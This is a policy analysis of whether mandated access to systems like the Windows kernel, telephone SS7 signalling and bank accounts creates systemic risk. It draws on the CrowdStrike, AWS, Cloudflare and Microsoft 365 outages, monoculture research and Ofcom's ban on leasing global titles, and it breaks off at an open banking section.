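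Apple's experience suggests that moving security products into user mode was technically possible well before 2024. Security products for the Mac used to rely on kernel extensions, Apple's equivalent of kernel drivers. In 2019 Apple introduced Endpoint Security, an interface that lets a user-mode program receive reports of events such as a file opening or another program starting. For some events macOS only reports what has happened, but for others it holds the action until the security program allows or denies it. If the program doesn't respond by a deadline, macOS shuts it down and the computer keeps running. The next version of macOS, in 2020, stopped loading many of the older kernel extensions by default.

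This is mediated access, which Apple offers to outside companies it has approved. CrowdStrike sells a version of Falcon that uses it. Apple protected its kernel without shutting out security vendors, so the contrast Microsoft's spokesman drew is misleading. Microsoft would have met paragraph 42 if it had built a similar interface, used it for Defender and documented it for rivals.

Apple did have an easier job. It sells no business security product comparable to Falcon, so rivals had less reason to suspect that the change was meant to favor Apple's own product. It has also long dropped old functions and expected developers to adapt. Microsoft's customers run much older software on hardware from many manufacturers, and they complain when an update breaks that software.

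Linux is another useful comparison because no such undertaking applies to it. In June 2024, a month before the outage, Red Hat, which sells a business version of Linux, warned customers that computers running one of its new kernel versions could crash if Falcon was installed. The fault was unrelated to the one in July and affected far fewer machines. It is evidence that security companies seek deep access, and sometimes crash computers with it, even when no regulator has required that access. It is weaker evidence of what Microsoft would have done without its promise, because anyone can modify and distribute the Linux kernel, so no single owner could have closed it to security companies.

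### The best case for Microsoft

A lawyer advising Microsoft in, say, 2015 could still have warned against moving all security software out of the kernel. Symantec and McAfee had fought PatchGuard, a much milder restriction, and Microsoft had made concessions within weeks while the Commission was watching. Paragraph 42 existed because security vendors had asked for it. The bar on circumvention gave those vendors another argument against any redesign they disliked.

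Later disputes would have strengthened the advice. Kaspersky filed antitrust complaints about how Windows 10 treated rival antivirus products. It dropped them in 2017 after Microsoft agreed to give antivirus makers more time to review the final versions of Windows updates and to let them use their own alerts when a customer's licence expired, according to IT Pro's *Kaspersky drops antitrust complaints against Microsoft*. Removing every rival's kernel driver was likely to lead to a larger complaint than one over expiry notices.

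In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show millions of users the browser choice screen it had promised in 2009. Unlike the interoperability undertaking, the browser commitments were legally binding, and a company that breaks binding commitments can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover (European Commission, 2013). Even so, the fine probably made Microsoft's lawyers more cautious about its other promises to the Commission.

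Rivals would also have had a reasonable technical argument for kernel access. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows design, told Geller (2026), a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, that Windows can notify a kernel driver when a process is created, and the driver can end the process before it does anything. Software in user mode learns of the process only after it has started, which may be too late if a malicious process is short-lived. Programs in user mode are also slower when they need services from the operating system. Tony Anscombe of ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, worried that customers would turn off protection if it slowed their computers.

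Tampering is another problem with moving security software out of the kernel. Jeff Tang, an independent consultant on Windows security, told Geller that a security program in user mode has the same powers as the malware it is meant to stop, so each has the same opportunity to shut the other down. Ransomware gangs already use tools designed to disable security products. If Microsoft had expelled vendors from the kernel and left them with only the user-mode functions that Windows then offered, it would have reduced one kind of outage but made attacks easier, so it had to build better functions first.

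Parity also has a drawback. Without it, Microsoft could have kept its own driver in the kernel, where it would be faster and better protected from tampering, and required everyone else to use an interface. Under paragraph 42, it had to share kernel access or give it up. If Microsoft's driver was better made than its competitors', that was a loss for customers. But a single driver protecting most of the world's Windows computers would be a larger monoculture than Falcon, and a faulty update could crash far more machines.

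All this makes it plausible that competition law delayed a redesign, but no direct evidence has emerged, such as a plan that Microsoft shelved on legal advice or a proposal that it put to the Commission and withdrew. Much of the legal risk would also have existed without the undertaking, since Kaspersky or anyone else could complain under general competition law. Ordinary commercial and technical reasons could also explain why the redesign did not happen sooner. It was expensive and difficult, outside security products helped to make Windows attractive to businesses, and no failure before July 2024 had been large enough to make customers demand a change.

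The undertaking therefore deserves little of the blame for the outage. It prevented Microsoft from reserving the kernel for itself, and it may have made Microsoft more hesitant about the user-mode option, which remained open. It did not prevent a rule on staged updates, which would have contained the damage.

### The redesign since the outage

On 10 September 2024, Microsoft met security vendors and government officials from the United States and Europe to discuss how to make Windows more resilient (Microsoft, *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers*, 2024). Two months later, it announced that it was developing ways for security products to work outside the kernel. Involving vendors and officials from the start had a legal advantage as well as a technical one, because a vendor that helped design an interface will find it harder to claim that the interface was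 designed to exclude it.

Microsoft called the result the Windows endpoint security platform, where an endpoint is any computer or similar device on an organisation's network. In July 2025 it gave selected members of the Virus Initiative a private preview. The partners included CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix, Trend Micro and WithSecure (Redmond Channel Partner, 2025). CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* quotes Microsoft as saying that the process had to be "equal and transparent" for the whole community to take part.

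The process was less transparent from outside. Participants signed confidentiality agreements, and most of the companies that Geller approached in early 2026 declined to be interviewed. About 100 companies belonged to the Virus Initiative, but only about a dozen were working closely with Microsoft on the kernel changes. Those companies had most of the market, so it made sense to start with them. But a small vendor outside the group would have to use an interface that its largest competitors had helped to shape.

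The work was slow because every product used the kernel differently. Microsoft asked vendors to list all their products' features to learn which abilities the new interfaces had to preserve, and some vendors had to go through decades of code to answer. The vendors then wrote software for interfaces that Microsoft was still changing. In March 2026 Geller reported that customers might wait years for results. Microsoft delivered its own part sooner than that, making the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November.

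Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes a design in which a security product runs in user mode and specifies which events Windows should report to it and how to respond to them. Windows does the work that requires deeper access, including filtering the events and enforcing the product's decisions. The first release covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager (which tracks the resources that programs are using). The product can block events as well as observe them, which appears to answer Yosifovich's complaint that user-mode software is notified too late. Windows also has ways to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up, which is aimed at the problem that kept so many computers restarting in July 2024.

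The platform does not yet replace everything that kernel drivers do. Sophos, a British security company, has described five drivers in its Windows product. Two handle network traffic, for example to block dangerous websites and inspect data for signs of an intrusion, and Microsoft does not list network traffic among the areas the first release will cover. A third is a small driver that loads early in start-up. Windows requires one from every security vendor that wants its main program to run as a protected process, shielded from tampering. The last two record activity on the computer, block ransomware and protect Sophos's own software. The platform could take over some of that work, but how well it resists tampering will be clear only when attackers try to disable products that depend on it.

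Adoption has barely begun. Bitdefender planned to use the platform in its free antivirus program by the end of 2026, and Sophos gave the same date for its business product. CrowdStrike expects to follow with Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, and ESET in February. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI have said only that they will adopt it in the first half of 2027.

The vendors also describe the platform differently. Bitdefender calls it an alternative foundation outside the kernel. CrowdStrike says it will "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon's customers already have, so Falcon's driver is evidently staying for now. Anscombe expects some products to run partly in the kernel and partly outside it while their makers move the simpler functions first. Yosifovich doubted that security products could leave the kernel completely without major re-engineering or a loss of power.

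Vendors can therefore use the platform and still keep code in the kernel. Microsoft speaks of reducing reliance on kernel drivers but does not appear to have set a date for excluding them. How much safer Windows becomes will depend on which code vendors move out of the kernel. In Falcon's case, the most important piece is the interpreter that reads the channel files. If CrowdStrike moved other functions but left the interpreter in the kernel, customers would be relying mainly on the company's new checks and staged releases.

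### Will Microsoft Defender face the same limits?

Microsoft has said that Defender will adopt the platform too, with a preview in the first quarter of 2027. This is encouraging because Microsoft intends its own product to use the interface it is offering to competitors. But the date is only for a preview, and it doesn't settle whether Defender will also give up its kernel drivers.

The undertaking poses little legal difficulty as long as every security vendor may keep a kernel driver. That would change if Microsoft closed the kernel to outside security products but left Defender's drivers in place. Assuming the undertaking still stands, paragraph 42 would then entitle rivals to the interfaces those drivers use, and Microsoft would have to give them kernel access again. To close the kernel and keep its promise, Microsoft would have to remove Defender's drivers as well.

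Even then, Microsoft would have an advantage, because it writes both Defender and Windows. Suppose Defender has a driver that detects a type of attack. Microsoft could move that code into Windows, call it a feature of the operating system, and truthfully say that Defender no longer runs in the kernel. This might be sensible engineering if Windows passed the results to every security product. If only Defender received them, or received them sooner, rivals could say that Microsoft had circumvented its commitment. A regulator would have to decide where the antivirus program ends and the operating system begins, a question that was also difficult in the earlier browser cases.

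Outsiders can check some of this. A researcher can list the drivers that load on a Windows computer, see whether Defender's are among them, and compare the interfaces Defender calls with those Microsoft has documented. Researchers can also measure speed. If Defender depends on the same interface as Falcon, any delay will affect Microsoft's customers as much as CrowdStrike's, so Microsoft will have a commercial reason to fix it. But if Defender has a faster route of its own, the delay will harm only its competitors, giving them grounds for the complaint that Microsoft's lawyers had most reason to fear.

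## Large outages with no access mandate

Between October 2025 and November 2026, faults at Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Microsoft each interrupted services in many countries. Each fault was in a part of the company's own systems that no competition authority had required it to open to a rival. The outages are therefore a useful comparison for CrowdStrike's, because they show how far one company's fault can spread when no mandate is involved.

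### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other businesses from groups of data centres called regions. Many outside customers and many of AWS's other services depend on its database service, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the addresses of machines. The right addresses change constantly, so AWS updates them automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one component, the planner, produces new lists of addresses, and another, the enactor, puts them into effect. AWS runs three copies of the enactor so that updates continue if one breaks.

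Extra enactors were there for resilience, but late on 19 October, Pacific time, two enactors in the Northern Virginia region interfered with each other. One was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, the second enactor had installed a much newer list there, and the slow one overwrote it. The second enactor then ran its routine clean-up of very old lists and deleted the list the slow one had just installed. DynamoDB's name now led to no address, and no enactor could fix this without human help.

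Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in less than three hours. By then the failure had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Servers already running kept working. But the system that manages the physical machines beneath them relied on DynamoDB to track those machines, and it had lost its connections to many of them. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to re-establish so many connections at once that they timed out before it could finish. AWS had no recovery procedure for this, so engineers held back new requests and restarted the system piece by piece.

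New servers then came into use before AWS had sent them their network settings. Automatic health checks wrongly marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, which caused more connection errors. AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 pm on 20 October, fourteen and a half hours after it began.

Some effects reached other regions. Certain customers there could not sign in to AWS's management console. For a time, some users of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries in any region because Redshift looked up their permissions in Northern Virginia. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies.

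The outage also cut off people who had never dealt with AWS. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that HubSpot, which sells marketing software, moved scheduled emails and other background work to a backup queue, but a defect in how it replayed that work prolonged the disruption after AWS had recovered. Parametrix, the source of the $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, put direct losses to American companies at $500 million to $650 million, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026).

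### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and filtering out attacks. One of its products scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model needs a file that lists the traits, or features, it should use. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network because attackers keep changing their methods. CrowdStrike sent out channel files so quickly for much the same reason.

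At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database behind the file. The query that built the file did not specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the traffic software could accept at most 200. Cloudflare (2025) found that the duplicates pushed the file over that limit.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new version crashed and showed visitors an error page. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked people. Customers on the old version who did not use the score noticed nothing. Even this small variety within one company's product reduced the damage.

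Cloudflare had been introducing the permission change gradually, but this did not contain the fault because Cloudflare sent every new file to its whole network. Each file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the database the query reached, so websites repeatedly recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which it hosts elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic by 14:30 and full service by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

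Cloudflare's outage closely resembles CrowdStrike's. Both companies trusted a data file that their own systems had produced and sent it to everyone at once. Cloudflare has since promised to check such files as strictly as customer input. The main difference is that Cloudflare ran all the affected machines and could replace the file centrally, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to fix their computers one by one.

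Other outages that autumn had similar causes. On 29 October, a software defect let a faulty configuration into the network that delivers many Microsoft services, causing an outage that CRN describes in *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft's outage a year later casts more doubt on whether staged release can prevent systemic failure. In July 2026 Microsoft updated the gateway servers that carry traffic to Microsoft 365, its email and office service, releasing the update in stages over several weeks. It saw no problems for more than three months. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Microsoft had tested the servers under heavy load only on older, weaker hardware, which was less susceptible to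 the defect.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that together exposed the defect. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service, by the company's preliminary account. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, had moved onto the gateways that serve Exchange Online, its email system. North American traffic then reached its daily peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and without the defect the servers would have handled the load.

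Instead, the servers began to freeze. Microsoft's systems automatically sent the traffic to the servers that still worked, which overloaded them too, and within two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but didn't, because of a separate problem. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and reached 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) ranks it among the biggest in the service's history.

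Microsoft 365 is subject to some access mandates. In September 2025 Microsoft promised the European Commission that products competing with Teams would work better with its other software. But none of the causes Microsoft has identified for the outages involves a competitor's product.

Attackers caused none of these outages, which is fairly typical. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, though one followed drone strikes on data centres in the Middle East.

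### The monoculture argument

Security specialists were warning about this kind of dependence more than twenty years earlier. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) discussed Windows, which then ran on well over 90% of personal computers. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, had recently spread rapidly through Windows computers because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws.

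The paper distinguishes two kinds of protection. Redundancy, such as a second server ready to take over, works against random breakdowns because two machines seldom break at once. It does little against a failure that spreads, since a backup with the same flaw will fail under the same attack. An organisation needs a different kind of system to protect against spreading failures.

Geer and colleagues also argued that the monoculture persisted because Microsoft tied its programs together through complex, undocumented interfaces, so customers could not replace one program without replacing them all. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in government or in any critical industry. They also recommended an access mandate as a security measure, under which Microsoft would have to publish its interfaces so that alternatives could work with its products.

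The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade body that published the paper, had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust proceedings but said that it and the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake after the paper appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

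Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, called the extra risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Attackers prefer common products because they offer more victims, and an infection spreads faster when most machines it reaches are vulnerable. Each new customer slightly increases the penalty for all the others.

One objection is that variety costs money. Schneier (2010), who had helped write the original paper seven years earlier, acknowledged in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that a company running two systems has to pay for expertise in both. There may also be too few products to choose from. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using ten operating systems with no shared code would have about a tenth of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three suitable for personal computers.

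Variety can also create faults. Rich (2010) points out in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* that variety lowers the risk of one catastrophic failure but gives attackers more places to try and the system more places to break. Different products may work badly together. In 2026 L3Harris Technologies, a contractor, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router for a network shutdown that grounded American flights.

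Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, defend monocultures more directly. They argue that a single product is a sensible choice if software automatically varies each copy, so that an attack designed for one copy fails on others. Microsoft added such a feature to Windows Vista. It makes many attacks harder but does little against a vendor's own mistake. For example, CrowdStrike's file would have crashed every copy regardless of how Windows had arranged its memory.

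Another weakness of the original argument is that products from different companies often contain the same parts. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that programs use to record events. Thousands of products included it, so a customer who bought from several suppliers could be exposed through all of them.

Later evidence supports the monoculture argument with qualifications. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) cites two studies that found statistically significant security benefits from very diverse software. A survey, *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), describes a comparison of off-the-shelf products that found their natural differences help in building systems that can withstand attacks. But *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021), which modelled attacks on whole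 networks, found that diversity does not always improve security, because the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the alternatives. Most of this research concerns attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about accidental outages.

### One supplier or five

A simple model shows the benefits and limits of having several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has the same independent chance *p* each year of a fault that disables all its customers. With *n* suppliers, the chance that none fails in a given year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

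Suppose each supplier independently has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If one supplier serves everyone, everyone loses service about once in fifty years. If five suppliers each serve a fifth of users, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, which is about once in ten years, but each failure normally affects only a fifth of users. Most users lose service only if three or more suppliers fail, and the chance of that is about 0.008% a year. That figure overstates the risk of most users losing service at once, because it counts failures in the same year, which would seldom fall on the same day.

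A single supplier with a 2% chance of disabling all users causes the same average harm as five suppliers that each have a 2% chance of disabling 20% of users. In this model, competition replaces rare total failures with more frequent partial ones.

The last two rows of this table relax the model's assumptions.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that any supplier fails | Yearly chance that most users lose service | Average share of users disabled per year |
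|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Five independent suppliers | 9.6% | 0.008% | 2% |
| Five suppliers, with a quarter of each one's risk in a shared component | 7.7% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Five suppliers, four of them twice as likely to fail as the first | 16.8% | 0.04% | 3.6% |

Shared faults weaken the case for variety the most. If a quarter of each supplier's 2% risk comes from a component they all use, all five fail together about once in 200 years. That is a quarter of the risk with a single supplier, but more than sixty times the risk predicted by the independent model. Suppliers can also fail together without sharing any code. Microsoft described its two gateway systems as independent and different in design, yet problems with Teams shifted traffic from one to the other and helped overload the second. The same could happen across a whole market if one of five cloud companies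 failed and all its customers moved to the other four at once.

New suppliers may also be less reliable than the established one. If four entrants are each twice as likely to fail, the average harm nearly doubles, but the chance that most users lose service remains far below 2%. A regulator worried mainly about national emergencies might therefore still accept the entrants, even though a hospital that ends up with one of the less reliable suppliers is worse off.

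The comparison also depends on how harm grows with the number of users affected. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to the next hospital, unless its computers have failed too. Repair staff and spare equipment also run short when everyone needs them at once. If harm grows with the square of the number of users affected, five independent suppliers cause only about a fifth as much expected harm as one. Geer and colleagues believed that risk grew faster than the number of machines, but they based this on rules of thumb about the value of networks that they admitted were imprecise. Harm also depends on who the users are. CrowdStrike's share of its market was close to the model's one-fifth, but its customers included more than half of America's largest companies.

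The model also treats users as separate, when many depend on one another. A hospital might need a laboratory, a pharmacy, a payment company and an ambulance service. If all five organisations use different suppliers, a failure at any supplier disrupts the hospital, so its yearly risk of disruption is 9.6% instead of 2%. Signal's users were in a similar position in October 2025. They had not chosen AWS, and many probably did not know that Signal used it.

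### Judging a mandate by its effect on concentration

The outages at AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft show that an ordinary mistake at a company with enough customers can cause a systemic failure without any access mandate. This doesn't establish that mandates are harmless, because that would require comparing failure rates for similar systems with and without a mandate, and nobody appears to have collected those rates.

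A mandate should be judged by how it changes the existing risk. If it helps competitors win customers from a dominant supplier, it moves users from the first row of the table towards the second. The gain is smaller if all the competitors must use one interface that can fail, and average harm rises if the competitors are less careful than the company they replace.

The gain disappears if the mandate gives more companies access to a system that all users still depend on. Suppose five companies can reach the same central system, and a mistake by any of them can stop it for everyone. The chance of total failure is then 9.6%, nearly five times the risk with one company. The same formula applies to a secret that five companies hold, because any one of them can leak it.

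## Telephone signalling opened to new carriers

Telephone networks use Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) to find subscribers and route calls and texts. Through it, more than a thousand mobile operators can ask one another where a customer's phone is, because a call or text could not otherwise reach someone who is travelling. Any one of these operators can misuse the answers. Many of them entered the market after governments ended telephone monopolies, so SS7 can show whether laws that open a network to competitors also make it less safe.

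### How one network finds another's customer

SS7 dates from 1975. Older networks sent control tones down the same line as the conversation, and hobbyists imitated the tones to make free calls. SS7 moved the control messages onto separate links that customers could not reach, which protected networks from their customers but not from one another. According to *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, the design assumed that operators were trustworthy. This was reasonable when most countries had one telephone company. Each message gives its sender's address, but SS7 has no authentication, so the receiver cannot check that the address is genuine.

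When a customer of a British network lands in Spain and switches on a phone, the Spanish network notifies the British one that it is now serving the phone, and the British network records this. When a friend sends a text, the friend's network queries the British network to find out where to deliver it, then sends it to Spain. The networks address these messages with global titles, which look like ordinary mobile numbers, but operators reserve them for network equipment.

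A company with access to SS7 can ask where a phone is even when it has no call or text to deliver. The reply can identify the cell the phone is using, which in a city may locate the phone to within about a kilometre. The company can also falsely claim to be serving the phone, so that the owner's texts go to the company instead. Those texts may include login codes from banks and online services.

### What the law required and what operators sold

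New carriers needed interconnection to compete, so Congress required it in the US Telecommunications Act of 1996. Section 251 requires every carrier to connect with others, directly or indirectly. Under a parity rule, established local companies had to offer connections at least as good as their own. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also made them open parts of their signalling networks. New carriers could reach the established companies' databases only through switches that screened the messages, an early form of mediated access.

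A 1997 EU directive created similar duties to negotiate interconnection. In 2002 the EU replaced individual licences with a general authorisation, so new operators no longer had to wait for a regulator's approval. Since 2012 mobile operators in the EU have had to meet reasonable requests for wholesale roaming access, though the current rules let them refuse on objective grounds such as network integrity.

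These laws increased the number of companies that could send signalling messages, and the EU's general authorisation reduced the checks on who they were. But the laws did not require an operator to answer every message without checking it, or to let another company use its address.

Operators also connected their networks voluntarily. Vodafone and Telecom Finland made the first international roaming agreement for digital mobile phones in 1992, before any of these laws, because roaming customers brought in money. International roaming still rests largely on commercial agreements. The industry intended only mobile operators to join the exchange that carries much of this traffic, according to *Finding You* (2023), a report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

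Some operators give outsiders access anyway by leasing global titles to them. The lessee's messages carry the operator's address, so to the receiving network they appear to come from an established company. Many lessees have legitimate reasons to do this, such as running a mobile brand on another company's network or sending appointment reminders or login codes for businesses. But the GSMA, the operators' trade association, believes most lessees have alternatives, and it strongly recommends that its members not lease global titles. Ofcom found that eight operators with British numbers had 85 leasing arrangements with 75 companies.

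Adding members increases the risk even if almost every member is honest. If each member has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each year of abusing its access or losing control of it, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 1% with ten members and 63% with a thousand.

The law seems to have caused only a small part of the problem. Ofcom believed that leased addresses produced most of the malicious traffic from British numbers. Its evidence came largely from Enea, which sells signalling firewalls and gave Ofcom 64 examples of addresses, or groups of addresses, that had sent malicious messages. About 40% of the examples belonged to three operators that leased addresses. About 30% belonged to four operators that had denied leasing any, so they were either leasing addresses after all or sending the messages themselves. About a quarter came from number ranges that Ofcom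 had already withdrawn, for example after an operator went out of business. Enea chose the examples, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

An interconnection law might be partly to blame where an operator admitted under it then misused its own address. But the law did not require operators to lease addresses. They did so for the rent, and the harm fell on other networks' customers. Ofcom concluded that competition would not correct this.

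### Tracking, theft and surveillance

In December 2014 the Washington Post reported that two German researchers, Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl, had separately found ways to use SS7 to listen to calls and read texts. They presented their work at a hackers' conference in Hamburg that month. Engel had shown six years earlier that SS7 could reveal a phone's location.

Criminals used the same weakness in January 2017 to steal from German bank accounts. They already had the victims' banking passwords, but the banks also texted a code to confirm each transfer. The thieves redirected those texts to themselves through a foreign operator's network. O2-Telefónica, the victims' mobile operator, confirmed the attack to the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that May and said it had blocked the foreign operator.

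Surveillance companies sell tracking as a service, mostly to governments. Ofcom cites an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a group of journalists, which found that someone had used leased addresses to extract location data from a Mexican journalist's phone the day before the journalist was murdered. The timing does not prove that the killers had the data.

Miller and Lange (2026), in *Bad Connection*, traced two recent tracking campaigns. In November 2024 attackers used the addresses of operators in several countries to try to locate a company executive who was a customer of a Middle Eastern network. In February 2025 a second group sent another target a hidden text that instructed the SIM card to report the phone's location. A firewall blocked the text, and within minutes the group switched to 4G signalling. Miller and Lange linked this group to more than 15,700 tracking attempts since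 October 2022. They did not name a culprit and cautioned that an operator whose address appears in an attack may have played no part in it.

Intruders can also get in without buying or renting anything. *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators* (Daws, 2026) reports that a previously unknown group used compromised equipment inside Asian operators to intercept selected customers' texts, including login codes.

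In each of these cases, SS7 answered requests as its designers had intended, but the requests came from people they had never expected to admit. Testing would have exposed the mistake that crashed CrowdStrike's driver, but testing and gradual release offer no protection against this kind of misuse. The victims also had no say in whom they trusted, because any member of the signalling network can request information about any phone user. Falcon, by contrast, runs on a company's computers only if someone there decides to install it.

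The harm is usually narrower than in an outage. *Bad Connection* (2026), Citizen Lab's FAQ on the two campaigns, says that such operations typically target prominent people and are not used for mass surveillance. Ofcom warns that malicious messages could also disrupt whole networks, though it considers this rarer.

### Filtering and voluntary measures

Operators' main defence is a signalling firewall, which blocks messages that have no good reason to arrive from another network. But most messages between networks support legitimate roaming, and trackers exploit the same system (The Intercept, 2023), so a firewall cannot block every type of message that trackers use. It has to check whether individual requests are plausible, and attackers make that harder by spreading requests across many addresses.

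Miller and Lange found that operators seldom enforce even basic checks. Of the ten attacker-used SS7 addresses they examined, five had sent messages through an intermediary other than the one the operator had registered. A receiving network could treat such a mismatch as a warning.

The move to 4G was an opportunity to change the trust model. Its signalling system, Diameter, supports encryption and authentication between operators, but Miller and Lange report that operators have largely failed to use them. Many phones also register with 3G and 4G networks at the same time, so SS7, designed in the 1970s, can still reveal a 4G user's location. Under Britain's telecoms security code, operators should now treat incoming signalling as untrusted, with the necessary measures phased in between March 2024 and March 2028.

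American regulators have relied mainly on recommendations. In August 2017 the FCC advised carriers to adopt measures recommended by an expert council, including filtering and authenticating traffic between networks. Large carriers reported doing so, according to Cyber Security News, but Senator Ron Wyden later urged the FCC to set mandatory minimum standards. In March 2024 the FCC asked carriers about their defences and any attacks since 2018. It acknowledged, in a passage quoted by The Register, that the opportunity for abuse had grown as more networks and participants joined.

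In January 2025, after Chinese hackers had broken into at least eight American communications companies, the FCC ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. It reversed the ruling that November. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the majority called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and relied instead on carriers' voluntary commitments. These include faster repairs to vulnerable equipment and tighter access controls, which should help against break-ins but would do less against tracking requests from a company with legitimate access.

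The GSMA introduced a voluntary code for leasing addresses in March 2023. Under the code, operators should investigate prospective lessees, carry the lessees' traffic through their own networks and restrict it to the message types the declared service needs. Ofcom asked seven operators that leased addresses whether they followed the code. One was implementing it, two had adopted parts of it and four had done nothing.

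### Why access is hard to withdraw

A network can block any address it distrusts, as O2 did after the thefts in Germany. But a leased address identifies the operator that owns it, and several companies may be using that operator's addresses. Blocking all of them could cut off honest lessees and the operator's own travelling customers, and the attacker can move to another address. Enea described a case in which someone tracked a phone user in Latin America for about two years through hundreds of addresses.

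The operator that owns the address can end the lease, but it may not know who is using the address. A lessee can sub-lease it to a company the operator has never checked, and one operator told Ofcom that it did not think it could detect sub-leasing directly. Better vetting also has limits, since Enea linked all four of the largest lessors to malicious traffic, including the one with the most thorough checks.

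Enea's examples from withdrawn ranges suggest that other networks may continue to accept messages from the numbers after a regulator withdraws them. Publicity has not reliably stopped attacks either. In 2023 Citizen Lab identified a Swedish address as a frequent source of tracking requests. Miller and Lange then counted more than 1,700 further attacks from it between October 2023 and April 2025.

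### Banning the resale of access

Ofcom decided it could not make leasing safe. On 22 April 2025 it banned new leases of British global titles to third parties. Existing leases had to end by 22 April 2026, or by 22 October 2026 for two kinds of service that were harder to move. Ofcom also barred companies from creating global titles from numbers another operator had passed on to them, which would have been an easy way round the ban.

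Vodafone and Virgin Media O2 had suggested a milder rule that would allow leases but not sub-leases, with Ofcom approving each lessee. Ofcom rejected this because its evidence of abuse concerned direct lessees and sub-leases would be difficult to police. It also thought approving arrangements one by one would be impractical.

Under the ban, a company that needs global titles for a mobile service can still apply to Ofcom for its own numbers, which lets the regulator examine the applicant and hold it directly responsible. Applying may take smaller companies time and money, but it lets them compete without using another operator's numbers.

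The ban's effect on abuse is not yet clear, since the last transition period ended only in October 2026. The ban covers SS7 but not the 4G system, and it does not bind operators in Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which use British numbers but have their own regulators. The second group that Miller and Lange studied sent its 4G requests through a Jersey network, so the ban would not have stopped them. Jersey's regulator said in 2024 that it was inclined to follow Ofcom, and Guernsey's has proposed a ban.

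Attackers can also rent addresses in other countries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged those countries to act, according to TelecomTV's *Ofcom cracks down on exploitation of mobile networks by criminals*. But Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, complained that they had not copied the British restrictions. The British ban may still help foreign networks, because they tended to trust British addresses and were less likely to block them.

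The United States is considering a different restriction, which could conflict with carriers' duty to interconnect. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed rules for companies on its Covered List, which identifies suppliers it considers a national security risk. It is considering whether to forbid carriers from interconnecting with these companies without FCC authorisation. PolicyRisk's *FCC Bans Risky Firms from Phone Nets* notes that the FCC also asked whether this would release carriers from their duty to interconnect under section 251. Unless the FCC settles that question, a carrier that disconnects a dangerous partner may have to defend its decision under a law written to protect competitors.

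## Open banking and licensed access to accounts

Open banking lets customers share their bank data with other companies, or pay through them, without handing over a password. European and British law requires banks to support it. Like telephone signalling, it gives many companies access to a sensitive system, but each company must prove its identity and can get only what the customer has approved. It is the clearest case in which a mandate may have improved security, because many customers were already using a more dangerous method, giving other companies their bank passwords.

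### Sharing the password

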